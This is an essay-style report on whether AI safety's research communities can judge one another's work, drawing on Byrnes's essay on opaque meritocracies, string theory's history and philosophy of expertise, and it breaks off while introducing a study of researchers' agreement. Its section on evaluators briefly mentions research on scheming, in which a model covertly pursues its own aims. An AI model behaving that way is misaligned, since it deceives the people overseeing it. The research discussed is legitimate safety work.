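# Pluralism, shared standards and mutually opaque communities in AI safety research

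## The question and how AI safety research is divided

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The field includes mathematicians who prove theorems about idealised agents, engineers who test language models for dangerous abilities, and policy researchers who draft rules for the companies that build those models. Many of them have the same funders and read the same forums, but their methods have much less in common. A specialist in one part of the field may have no good way to tell strong work from weak work in another.

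In August 2026 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), posted an essay about externally opaque meritocracies on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. These are groups that select and reward good work competently, but whose competence outsiders cannot check. Byrnes argued that outsiders cannot tell such a group from a clique whose members promote one another. Many commenters disputed his examples from physics and philosophy, but one hoped that the field of AI safety would not turn into "a collection of mutually opaque meritocracies". Expert groups are mutually opaque when they cannot judge the quality of one another's work. A field made up of such groups could be full of competent people, yet nobody would be able to tell which parts of it deserved more money or more students.

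The commenter made four claims:

- Consensus is relative to a scientific culture and to how finely one divides it. Physics as a whole, high-energy physics and quantum gravity have different goals and standards of evidence, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the field" thinks a group competent until somebody says which field. Cultures also tend to split further as knowledge grows, and their criteria change.
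- AI safety should be pluralist about research programmes and strict about the artifacts that come out of them.
- Each subculture would need its own criteria of merit, and it is hard to define these so that they add up to something good for the whole.
- The scarce resource may be less money than the attention of grantmakers (people who investigate, recommend or decide grants for a funder) and the limits of what any one person can understand. Opaque work then goes unfunded by default, whether or not it is good.

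The commenter, who is inside the field, offered the policy as a personal view and the point about grantmakers as a possibility. The sections below test these conjectures in turn.

A research programme is a line of work that people pursue over years using shared assumptions, problems and methods. Greenspan described one in a roadmap for PIBBSS, a research organisation. That programme's working hypothesis is that tools similar to renormalization can explain how neural networks organise information. Renormalization is a technique physicists use to describe one system at different scales, leaving out the detail that does not matter at the scale of interest.

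An artifact is a checkable product of research, such as a proof, a dataset, a replicated experiment, a tool or a recorded prediction. A more ambitious example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a forum post, treats safety cases as artifacts of applied science but warns that no cohesive scientific framework yet exists for constructing them. It compares this to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics. This is a problem for a policy of strictness, because a funder could demand a safety case and still be unable to check its central steps.

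A local standard is a criterion for judging work within one research community. For instance, researchers who study the internals of models may ask whether an explanation lets them predict what the model will do next. A collective standard is a criterion for comparing work from different communities. The obvious candidate is the amount of harm a piece of work prevents, and most people in the field could accept it in principle. It is much less clear how anyone would estimate and compare that amount for a theorem and a policy brief.

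### What counts as AI safety

AI safety researchers disagree about what belongs to their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a definition they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many researchers would accept this definition if shown it, but object that the same researchers often talk and act as though it were false.

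Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two narrower definitions of AI safety. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. They find this view in the self-description of the AI Alignment Forum, a research forum connected to LessWrong, and in papers that use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. This definition treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this excludes theoretical arguments about advanced agents and governance proposals such as licences for models trained with a great deal of computing power. Each definition therefore demotes a different community, and a researcher's choice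 between definitions indicates a good deal about whose work they will take seriously.

Other writers divide the field differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing *unintended* harm, and applies this definition to settings without an adversary. On that definition, defence against deliberate attackers belongs to AI security, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as safety.

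They argue that the wide definition is the best one to adopt. The borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they evaluate research, and which experts politicians hear from. Under the wide definition, they argue, people would weigh every effort to reduce harm on its merits. They also want researchers who study social harms to work much more closely with those who study catastrophic harms. They may well be right about who should be included, but including more people does not by itself help researchers judge one another's work. In a wider field, more kinds of work compete for the same grants, and no single evaluator understands all of them.

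### The research communities

In this report, a research community is a group of people who work on related programmes and judge one another's results. Many researchers belong to more than one of the six communities below.

People who do empirical work on current models change how a developer trains, supervises or deploys a system, and then measure the effect. A typical example is scalable oversight, which covers techniques for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. In one such technique, debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a person who could not have assessed the answer alone. To test a technique, researchers pick a task on which the model's ability lies between a supervisor's and an expert's, let the supervisor try the technique, and have the expert grade the outcome. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that researchers hope what works there will also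 work where no expert exists. A good result in this community is a measured improvement on a real model. It tends to appear first as a preprint or on a company's website, and sometimes later at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML.

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model turns its input into its output. Those in the mechanistic branch look for a causal account of the computation inside the network, and value explanations that let people predict and steer what the model does. They publish on forums and company pages as well as at conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so rediscover methods that already exist. This is a milder problem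 than mutual opacity, because the academics understood the new papers well enough to recognise their own methods in them. The newcomers, if the complaint is fair, had not read the academics' work.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what capable goal-directed systems would be like, whatever their design. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a quarter of a century ago. A good result is a theorem, or a definition that makes a vague worry precise enough to prove things about. Selection theorems, for example, derive what sort of agent a given environment and a pressure such as natural selection will produce. Other theorists argue informally, for example that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to accumulate resources. Most of this work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Theorists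 disagree about which concepts are basic and how their subject makes progress, and some think it is too early to insist on answers.

Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave when someone tries to make them misbehave. In red-teaming, testers specify what an ill-intentioned user wants, knows and can do, then play that user. A good evaluation gives a developer or a government reliable information about how a current model will behave in use, so speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI development. Evaluators therefore rely on preprints and their own websites, and their work gets less scrutiny from outsiders as a result. Some critics fear that work on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, comes mostly from a small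 set of overlapping authors who already expect to find it and may read too much into what they see.

In governance, researchers propose rules and institutions, such as audits of AI systems during development and after release. They publish policy reports and papers but disagree on what counts as success. An academic may be content with an analysis that survives expert criticism. Some political advocates consider a good proposal incomplete until someone has turned it into language a legislature could pass, and they suspect that grantmakers with research backgrounds keep funding more ideas because they know how to appreciate them. Governance may be less closed to outsiders than technical work. A reader who replied to Transformer's article doubted that its charge of insularity applied much, if at all, to governance.

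Sociotechnical researchers study AI systems together with the people and organisations around them. They look for harms such as leaks of private data or wider economic inequality, and a good result documents how such a harm arises in practice or what would reduce it. Their best-known venue is FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. This community is closer to the others than it may seem. Curtis, Iyer, Kirk-Giannini, Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* with others, including people from organisations concerned with democracy and public policy. Some such co-authors could serve as bridging evaluators, meaning people competent enough in two communities to judge work from both, though co-writing a joint agenda is weak evidence of that competence.

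### Who passes judgement

A company first judges its research when it decides whether to allow publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the review process there was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look and seldom about its rigour. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company, but if it is accurate, outsiders see only company research that has already been filtered for reasons unrelated to quality.

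Standing on the forums depends on the regard of other members, which is a local standard. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. Krueger has warned that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established academics to regard its users as confident amateurs.

Machine learning conferences offer something closer to judgement by strangers, but many safety researchers do not publish there. Transformer reports that when Krueger asked some of them why, they said that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. Peer review in computer science also has problems, since reviewing is unpaid and laborious, and enough reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML condemned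 the practice. However, the field may not be retreating from academia as much as this suggests. The same reader who defended governance research replied to Transformer that most scholars in MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, do publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that academics find uninteresting. The reply gives no figures, but even if it is right, some work that safety researchers value does not interest academics, as one would expect where local standards differ.

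Fellowships like MATS decide who enters the field. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 forum post, cites Boyd Kane's claim that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors. If that is roughly right, a research programme with no available mentors will struggle to recruit, however promising it is.

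Funders are another group in AI safety. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at perhaps 30 to 60, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that their scarcity slows the whole field. Many funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer.

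None of these gatekeepers needs the agreement of the others. A team with a grant can ignore the conferences, and a company can publish whatever its lawyers allow on its own website. There is also no obvious candidate to take charge. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on how the field might organise itself, argues that the large AI companies are a poor source of common goals because they compete with one another and follow short-term commercial incentives, even though they have the most prominent voice and most of the infrastructure. The essay proposes starting with many small collaborations between disciplines, each of which would work out a shared language for one problem. Larger collaborations could grow from these. This is a plausible but slow way to produce bridging evaluators, and the essay concedes that academics are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines at present.

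### Does the field have a paradigm?

Many alignment researchers say they lack common standards because their field is "pre-paradigmatic". The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn used "paradigm" both for all the techniques and values that a scientific community shares and for a single achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that later researchers take as their model. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each argue from their own foundations and dispute what the problems are. Once it has one, researchers stop defending the foundations and work on puzzles, and they can usually tell when a colleague has solved one.

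One alignment researcher from outside effective altruism objected on LessWrong that hardly anyone uses the label "pre-paradigmatic" except on the forums of effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). The researcher argued that many others have already chosen a paradigm and used it to design safety mechanisms, but get less recognition than people who say everything is still open. The label can also be convenient, because anyone who holds that all existing approaches are fundamentally flawed need not read them, and funders who say they want pre-paradigmatic work give researchers a reason to stay pre-paradigmatic.

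The same critic suggested that even agent foundations is paradigmatic within its own tribe, just as interpretability is within the much larger tribe of machine learning. This seems closer to the truth than the idea that the field has no paradigm at all. Interpretability and scalable oversight researchers have model papers and familiar puzzles, but they lack an achievement that agent foundations researchers would also accept as a model. If so, Kuhn's account of young sciences would be a poor guide to what happens next, since each community could mature by its own standards while they all became more opaque to one another.

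Some researchers who accept the label doubt that time alone will solve the problem. In most sciences, experiments eventually provide evidence against one of two rival theories. Rival approaches to alignment often rest on different views of how systems more capable than today's will behave, and researchers differ over how much experiments on weaker systems can show about that. The proposed remedy is to have each research programme state its assumptions, and then to pay people to challenge them. Others, especially theorists, would rather leave the field unsettled for a while, because they think that deciding early what counts as research removes some of the freedom needed to work on deep problems.

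## When outsiders cannot tell a meritocracy from a clique

Each community in AI safety has some way of rewarding good work. Byrnes's essay is about how those rewards look to people who cannot follow the work but whose support the community may need, such as voters, politicians and funders.

Whether outsiders can check a group's competence depends on their skill, how much time they have, and what they want to know. A mathematician may be able to check a string theorist's geometry but not whether the theory describes gravity.

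A group can publish everything it does and still be opaque, because outsiders may be unable to assess the work. Opacity therefore differs from secrecy, which ends with publication, and from jargon, which a good translator can remove. The philosopher Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a novice can fully understand a statement, such as "The universe has ten dimensions", and still have no means of assessing it. Difficult work is not necessarily opaque, since anyone can see whether a nuclear reactor produces electricity, even though few people could design one.

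### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes calls the clique a cabal. The argument that outsiders cannot tell it from an opaque meritocracy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most outsiders lack the time and skill to work through the technical debate and come out with the right answer.
2. Failing that, only an artifact that almost anyone can verify, and that bears on the exact question in dispute, would settle the matter for them.
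3. Some fields cannot produce such artifacts, even when their members are right.
4. In those fields, a sound group and a self-serving one look alike from outside.

Byrnes adds that critics can accuse the sound group of groupthink, and that if they convince the people who control jobs and funding, the group may lose its position however good its work is.

The third premise is easiest to see in fundamental physics. Existing theory already predicts the result of every laboratory experiment run so far, so a better theory would have no unexplained laboratory results to account for. Byrnes contrasts this with geology, where the scientists who first worked out that continents move could keep collecting evidence until even the doubters accepted it. Philosophers cannot settle arguments this way, which on his account is why bad philosophical ideas last so much longer than bad scientific ones.

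The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which rules out all the indirect evidence people ordinarily use to decide whom to trust, such as credentials, reputations, conflicts of interest and past successes. If some of that evidence is any good, the conclusion is too strong.

A commenter also worried that nothing could count against the argument. If somebody denies that a particular group is an opaque meritocracy, Byrnes can reply that outsiders were bound to say so. Byrnes more or less admits this in the essay and treats it as an illustration of the point. But a cabal's defenders could say the same thing, so disagreement about an example is no evidence for Byrnes's reading of it. Byrnes later compared the examples to the perfect crystals in physics lectures, which explain a hypothesis without proving it. That is a fair use of examples, but they don't show how often the situation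 arises.

### When every judge is an outsider

Expert groups that are opaque to one another are harder to deal with than a single group that is opaque to the public. A government that is unsure about a single group can appoint a panel of experts from neighbouring fields. If those fields are also opaque to one another, each panellist can judge only some of the funding applications and may want the money for their own group. A vote would mostly reflect the size of each group.

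Outsiders also learn little from a field's confident dismissal of its critics. Gerard 't Hooft, a physicist whose work helped to found string theory's most fruitful branch, wrote that many onlookers who dispute the theory do not grasp its technicalities, and that "It goes without saying that we ignore them." Philip Anderson, a leading theorist of the physics of solids and liquids, complained that outsiders treated people in his field as "a bunch of ninnies". Greenspan (2022), in *Holography, Application, and String Theory's Changing Nature*, quotes both men and sees a similar distrust in them. Either may have been right about the people he had in mind. But according to Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?*, healthy communities of experts also systematically dismiss outsiders, so the habit does not distinguish them from unhealthy ones.

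Ignorance can look like mutual opacity but is much easier to fix. One commenter on Byrnes's essay had raised agent foundations with a few people doing more empirical alignment work, most of them new to the field. They seldom called it a cabal and more often asked what it was. Some of them might be able to judge it well after a month's reading.

### String theory after 2006

String theory describes the basic constituents of nature as tiny vibrating strings. Physicists became interested in it as a theory of quantum gravity after 1974, when Joël Scherk and John Schwarz noticed that it contained a particle that could carry the gravitational force. Byrnes thinks they had good reasons to pursue it. A universe of strings would obey Einstein's theory of gravity and contain the general kind of particle physics that experimenters observe, and the theory would give answers about exploding microscopic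 black holes, which existing theory does not. By the 2000s, on this account, string theorists filled fundamental theory departments and judged one another by measures that outsiders could not understand.

In 2006 Peter Woit and Lee Smolin each published a popular book that called string theory a failure. Byrnes believes they won over much of the public and some department chairs, hiring committees and grant officials, who did not understand the theory themselves. In the early 2010s the Large Hadron Collider failed to find the "superpartner" particles that string theory predicts. Many people took this as a refutation, although the theory had never implied that this particular machine would find them. Byrnes concludes that string theorists now have to share their departments with people whose ideas the real experts know to be hopeless.

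Byrnes was a physics student in those years, though not in fundamental physics, and is less sure of the history than of the physics. Several commenters with a closer view disagreed:

- A researcher who had worked on related mathematics had never met anyone who doubted that string theory was a meritocracy. By the time of the supposed revolt, it was famous as the place where the best high-energy physicists worked. The disappointment came from those same physicists, because the theory had produced no visible artifact for a long time and had little prospect of one.
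- A former string theorist was glad that other people were working on loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival, and suspected that it might turn out to be string theory in disguise. Another commenter thought the rival was making better progress.
- Someone else doubted that physicists divide neatly into believers and critics. Many who call themselves string theorists use its tools to study particle theories in general and do not claim that the world is made of strings.

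Greenspan, who earned a doctorate in this area before writing its history, gives dates that favour the commenters. In 1986, two decades before the popular books, the high-energy theorists Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow joked in print that superstring research might end up in schools of divinity.

The field had also begun to change direction before 2006. In the late 1990s string theorists developed holography, a conjectured correspondence between a theory that includes gravity and a theory of particles that does not. It allows a physicist to swap an intractable problem about strongly interacting particles for an easier one about a black hole. In 2001 Giuseppe Policastro, Dam Thanh Son and Andrei Starinets used it to study the quark-gluon plasma, a hot fluid that appears when gold nuclei collide at enormous speed. According to researchers in the area, most string theorists paid no attention.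 Three years later Son and Starinets, now with Pavel Kovtun, derived a simpler formula for how easily such a fluid can flow:

η/s ≥ ħ/(4πk_B)

Here η is the fluid's viscosity, s is its entropy per unit volume, and ħ and k_B are constants of nature. In 2005 experimenters at an American collider found that the real plasma comes close to this lower limit. The result caught string theorists' attention, and many of them moved towards problems that other physicists could test.

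This sequence makes it hard to believe that the books caused the change. They may have sped it up, since Greenspan reports that some people credit the public controversy with part of the turn to applications. Neither Byrnes nor the commenters give figures on jobs or grants, which would be the best evidence of whether the critics changed who got hired.

The commenters' other claim, that string theory was never opaque, is less convincing. Everybody may have known that the best people worked on it, but this shows only that string theorists had a high reputation. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely believed to be one, and outsiders can know about a reputation without being able to check whether it is deserved.

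Relations with condensed matter physics are a better test, and they come close to mutual opacity. In 2007 Kovtun, Son and Christopher Herzog worked with the condensed matter physicist Subir Sachdev to apply holography to his field, but most of his colleagues remained sceptical. Jargon was part of the problem. Greenspan notes that the laws of black hole thermodynamics are almost identical to ones these physicists use every day, but the papers presented them in unfamiliar notation. The larger obstacle was that holography works best for very symmetrical, idealised systems, whereas condensed matter physicists want to know how messy real materials behave. To use holography on metals, they also had to trust a "dictionary" for translating between the two theories without fully understanding why it works.

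The doubts were mutual. Hong Liu, who trained as a string theorist, proposed a black hole as a simple model of certain unusual metals. Anderson, who had also opposed particle physicists over the Superconducting Super Collider, replied that Liu had mistaken one physical property for the essence of the problem. Liu answered that the approach was worth pursuing whether or not someone found a conventional explanation. They shared much of the same mathematics but disagreed about what would count as a good answer.

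Sachdev did the most to overcome this. In 2010 he showed that the holographic description of these metals was related to a model that condensed matter physicists already trusted, and they began to take notice. Textbooks followed, and a few younger physicists trained in both subjects. This is a very clear case of a bridging evaluator, but Greenspan finds that the newcomers gained acceptance largely by adopting the values of condensed matter physics and leaving string theory behind.

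### Support without experiments

Physicists and philosophers kept arguing about whether a theory nobody can test is science. Gelman (2015), in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper*, quotes the journalist Natalie Wolchover's report on a three-day meeting about this question. Wolchover wrote, "Theory has detached itself from experiment," and attributed this to either overexcited theorists or nature.

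The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to explain how string theorists could be justified in trusting their theory without experimental confirmation. He points to three kinds of non-empirical support. Physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none as good. The theory turned out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain. And earlier theories with similar advantages, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, later passed experimental tests.

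These may be good reasons for a string theorist, but they are of little use to an outsider, because somebody has to judge how hard physicists looked for alternatives and whether the ones they rejected were as bad as they thought. A clique that controlled all the jobs would also find few alternatives, because it would hire nobody to look for them.

Cabrera, a philosopher at Kansas State University, argues that Dawid's arguments are better reasons to pursue a theory than to accept it. This makes the outsider's task easier, because a funder only has to decide whether string theory is promising enough for some people to keep working on it, not whether it is true. The funder can also judge a rival theory promising. Byrnes's essay gives reasons to think string theory is promising, but as one commenter noticed, this does not show that the other approaches cannot work.

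### Competent and self-serving

Another commenter thought the whole essay rested on a false dilemma between a meritocracy and a cabal. This seems right. A group can rank work very well by its own criterion while using that criterion to protect itself, or working on the wrong problem.

The blog post *Political Science* (2010) quotes Smolin's complaint that physics departments prefer "people with impressive technical skills and no ideas" to people with ideas of their own, partly because independent thinkers are hard to rank. Such a department is an efficient meritocracy, but Smolin objects that it selects for the wrong thing. He could accept proof that string theorists are brilliant and still make this objection.

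Outsiders would find it more useful to ask separately whether a group's members are skilled, whether its criteria favour work that matters for the outsiders' purpose, and whether its members benefit from keeping those criteria. A grantmaker may be able to answer the last question without reading any technical papers.

### The philosophers' revolt of 1979

Byrnes's other example comes from the memoir of Daniel Dennett, an analytic philosopher. Analytic philosophy, which prizes logic and explicit argument, dominated the American Philosophical Association in the 1970s. Philosophers from other traditions, among them admirers of recent French and German thought, felt shut out. They called themselves pluralists, and in 1979 they put up their own candidate for office, John Smith, a philosopher of religion at Yale. Smith's Yale colleague Ruth Marcus, a distinguished logician, attacked his career,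 books and character from the floor, but the pluralists won the vote. Dennett could not recall hearing a philosopher speak so ill of a colleague in public.

In Byrnes's view, an opaque meritocracy had lost to people who could not judge its work. However, the evidence comes from Dennett, who, as a commenter pointed out, was a partisan and relied heavily on the silly titles of his opponents' conference talks. One could dismiss David Hume the same way, since he might have called a talk "We Do Not Know The Sun Will Rise Tomorrow". The same commenter drew the opposite lesson. If philosophers have no experiments to correct them, criticism from outside the dominant school may be the only correction they get, and an association run by that school would tend to exclude it.

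Dennett's story shows how a vote can shift control in a mutually opaque field, though it does not settle who was right about the philosophy. Analytic philosophers lost control when more people turned up who did not accept their criteria. They did not have to become worse at philosophy or lose an argument first. The pluralists may have wanted only a share of the offices and the programme, and they could have had a good claim to that even if the analytic philosophers were excellent judges of analytic philosophy.

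### What a novice can still use

Goldman's paper is about a novice who has to choose between two disagreeing experts and has no time to become an expert. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use to choose.

The novice who listens to two experts argue usually cannot check their premises, but may notice that one always answers the other's points and gets no answer to their own. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the expert knows more, though it risks rewarding good debaters. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this risk ruins the test, because a well-prepared lobbyist will debate better than most genuine climate scientists.

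The novice can also count how many other experts agree, but Goldman shows that numbers may be worth nothing. Let H be the disputed claim. When a first expert, X, endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X endorses H | H is true) / P(X endorses H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false).

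Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, their two endorsements together multiply the odds by 16. But if Y follows X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's endorsement adds no evidence, and the multiplier stays at 4 no matter how many such followers X has.

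Anyone facing a possible clique can ask whether its members would have noticed if their leaders were wrong. This question is the most useful thing in the paper for that purpose, because it is more definite than a vague suspicion of groupthink. Goldman suggests two reasons to think the members would have noticed. They may have reached their leaders' conclusion by a separate route, such as their own experiment, or listened to the leaders' reasons and looked seriously for flaws.

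Levy doubts that a novice can answer Goldman's question. Scientists rightly depend on one another. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having checked it, and researchers abandon whole lines of work because colleagues have. How much dependence is healthy varies by field, and it takes an expert to judge. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of groupthink, for example, and a novice would have to decide whether the accusation is fair. Levy concludes that such criteria let people extend trust they already have to new sources, but do not help anyone who began by trusting the wrong people. This serious limit matters less to a funder who already has a few well-chosen advisers, but it makes the choice of those advisers very important.

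The third kind of evidence is credentials and the opinions of "meta-experts" (people who rate other experts). Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree are certifying that the student has mastered what they consider fundamental. If those people are a clique, they are certifying the student's loyalty to the clique's methods.

Evidence of interests and biases is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader needs no knowledge of oncology to find that troubling. Such evidence is less useful when a whole field shares a bias. Goldman mentions that a research community competing with its neighbours for money might habitually exaggerate the strength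 of its evidence to outsiders. Most AI safety groups depend on grants, so they share this motive, and pointing it out does not help anyone choose between them.

Goldman puts most hope in track records. A claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can assess later. His example is a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which few people can check now but anyone there can check on the day. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that this person has expertise, and may then give some trust to the people they train or recommend. But Huang, in *Track Records*, used a computational model to show that even people with perfect knowledge of everyone's record may fail to identify the experts. Under plausible conditions, a community that picks its sources by their records ends up with less accurate beliefs.

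Forecasts about what next year's language models will do can be checked within a year or so, but the disputed forecasts about AI systems far more capable than people may be checkable only when it is too late to use the answer.

### Islands and swamps

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen sorts fields by how well novices can assess them. A field is obvious if ordinary people can see whether its results are any good, as they can with axe-throwing or car repair, and subtle if they cannot. Novices can still assess a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. For instance, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and their reactors work, so novices have reason to trust particle physicists. A subtle field with no such links is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts.

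Nguyen's most likely examples of cognitive islands are morality and aesthetics. He also describes "cognitive swamps", such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests and links to other fields exist but are so hard to use that the field behaves like an island for a while. The term also plausibly describes much research on the safety of future AI and a good deal of string theory.

Some philosophers have argued that expert advice is useless in a field where only experts can recognise other experts, because only novices need the advice and they cannot tell who is qualified to give it. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are partial experts. If a student's adviser keeps producing arguments that the student would not have thought of but can see are better, the student has good reason to think that the adviser knows more. A person can also check someone's judgement on subjects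 they both know and then extend some trust to that judgement on subjects only the other person knows. A grantmaker who once did interpretability research could test a theorist this way, using questions about neural networks that both understand.

Mistakes can compound. A person with slightly bad judgement picks slightly bad advisers, who make that judgement worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and stresses that nobody in it need be lazy or dishonest. If he is right, the sincerity and hard work that tend to reassure visitors to a research community are poor evidence that its ideas are sound.

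Nguyen also argues that a cognitive island can have no "public license", meaning a way of evaluating experts that everyone accepts. People with different views will choose or rank the experts differently, so they cannot rely on experts to settle their dispute. In a mutually opaque field, the groups would therefore be unable to assemble a neutral panel of the best researchers, because they would disagree about who belonged on it. The problem is less severe in a swamp, where members may at least agree on some tests.

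### Success in neighbouring fields

Byrnes thinks it helps very little for a group that cannot prove itself on the question in dispute to do so on a related question that outsiders can check. String theorists proposed many surprising mathematical conjectures that mathematicians then proved. By Byrnes's account, Woit and Smolin replied in effect that string theorists should apply for mathematics grants. Byrnes does not find this reply wholly unreasonable, since people can be superb in one area and wrong in the next. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both have outstanding records in AI research but hold opposite views on whether AI might cause human extinction, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

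Nguyen's account of links helps to explain when success in one field supports claims in another. Working reactors support particle physics because they would probably not work if the relevant physics were false. A proof in geometry holds whether or not the universe contains strings, so it is little evidence about quantum gravity. The same is true of the quark-gluon plasma result. Greenspan treats holography in such applications as an instrument that physicists can use without believing that string theory describes the world. The result led nuclear physicists to welcome string theorists as contributors to their field, but it did not show that the critics were wrong about gravity.

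An outsider can ask whether a group's success in a neighbouring area would have been likely even if its disputed claim were false. Suppose an AI safety group correctly predicts how present-day models behave under pressure, using the same assumptions it applies to future systems. That success would support those assumptions to some extent. If the group's members are merely excellent programmers, that is evidence of little besides talent. Byrnes is right that talent does not transfer reliably, but seems too pessimistic about successes that depend on the disputed assumptions.

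### The median researcher and the selective club

In *The median researcher problem*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2024) claims that roughly median researchers decide which ideas spread in a field, and suggests that it may therefore not help much if the best researchers can recognise good work. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, papers with terrible statistics will circulate widely, even though the best researchers can see what is wrong with them. A small community of unusually capable people could therefore outperform a whole field, because its median member would be better at choosing which ideas to pass on. Wentworth names LessWrong as a community that could do this, and adds that other fields may not recognise it.

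The evidence for the claim is thin. Wentworth points to a large gap in average IQ between students in fields whose results replicate badly and those in fields whose results replicate well. Even if the gap is as wide as Wentworth believes, there are other possible explanations. Commenters suggested that some fields attract weaker research because exciting results there are hard to check, and that in engineering even a mediocre worker can see whose machine works. Others thought that influence belongs mainly to laboratory heads or a small minority of prolific researchers. One remembered a scientist who knew before psychology's replication crisis that most work in their field was shaky, but carried on because "this is the way the game is played". If that attitude was common, the median researcher understood the problem but lacked a reason to act on it. One reader also distrusted any theory that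 explains why its author's own community is cleverer than everyone else.

Byrnes accepts the idea but adds that a median researcher who can recognise good work must also care about it and be free to praise it and to attack bad work in public. He thinks string theory and analytic philosophy met these conditions until the rebels enlarged the group whose opinions counted, which lowered the median.

The obvious defence is to control who gets in. Wentworth has advised alignment researchers to form a club for people who are really good at the work. Byrnes imagines it rejecting 99% of applicants after existing members aggressively examine their skill and judgement. Such a club might find a few funders who believed in it and make excellent progress. But outsiders would see a small group that admits only people its members approve of, which is also how a cabal would look. Byrnes expects critics to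 call it a cabal and many people to believe them.

Another problem, which Byrnes does not dwell on, is that the club's members would inherit its founders' judgement. Strict selection would keep standards high if the founders were right about what makes good alignment research, but if they were slightly wrong, it would exclude the people most likely to tell them. The members' agreement would then count for little more than the founders' opinion. The founders could not easily tell whether they were wrong, because everyone they respected would be in the club. A club that recruited some able people who rejected its main assumptions would be less comfortable, but outsiders would have more reason to trust what it agreed on.

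Byrnes has no great solution but recommends clear explanations and outreach, which should help a little. One theorist in the comments agreed but warned that explaining this kind of research is often as hard as doing it, because people can explain an idea clearly only once they understand it. The theorist had long tried to interest others in a programme that combines agent foundations with the science of complex systems. A small proof finally looked likely to win their interest. It establishes a limit on the size of a collective of AI agents, given how fast its members communicate and how they are connected. Anyone with the mathematics can check the proof without accepting the rest of the programme, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether the rest is worth their time.

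## How far AI safety researchers agree about good work

Byrnes and the commenters argued from examples, and none of them had measured how well experts judge one another. Researchers can measure at least parts of this: how often judges within one research community agree about the same work, how often judges from different communities agree, and how much contact the communities have. If two communities were mutually opaque, judges would agree fairly well within each community and poorly across them. Poor agreement across communities is not evidence of opacity if judges within a single community also disagree, because it would be expected anyway.

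Any figure for agreement has to be set against chance. Two people who choose between two proposals by tossing coins will agree half the time. Two committees that each accept a random quarter of the papers they see will agree on 62.5% of them, mostly rejections. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would make them, and 1 when they always agree.

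### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The best evidence on agreement within one community comes from a study of AI models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones, using experienced researchers' opinions as the answer key. They recruited ten empirical safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from MATS and from Constellation, an independent research centre.

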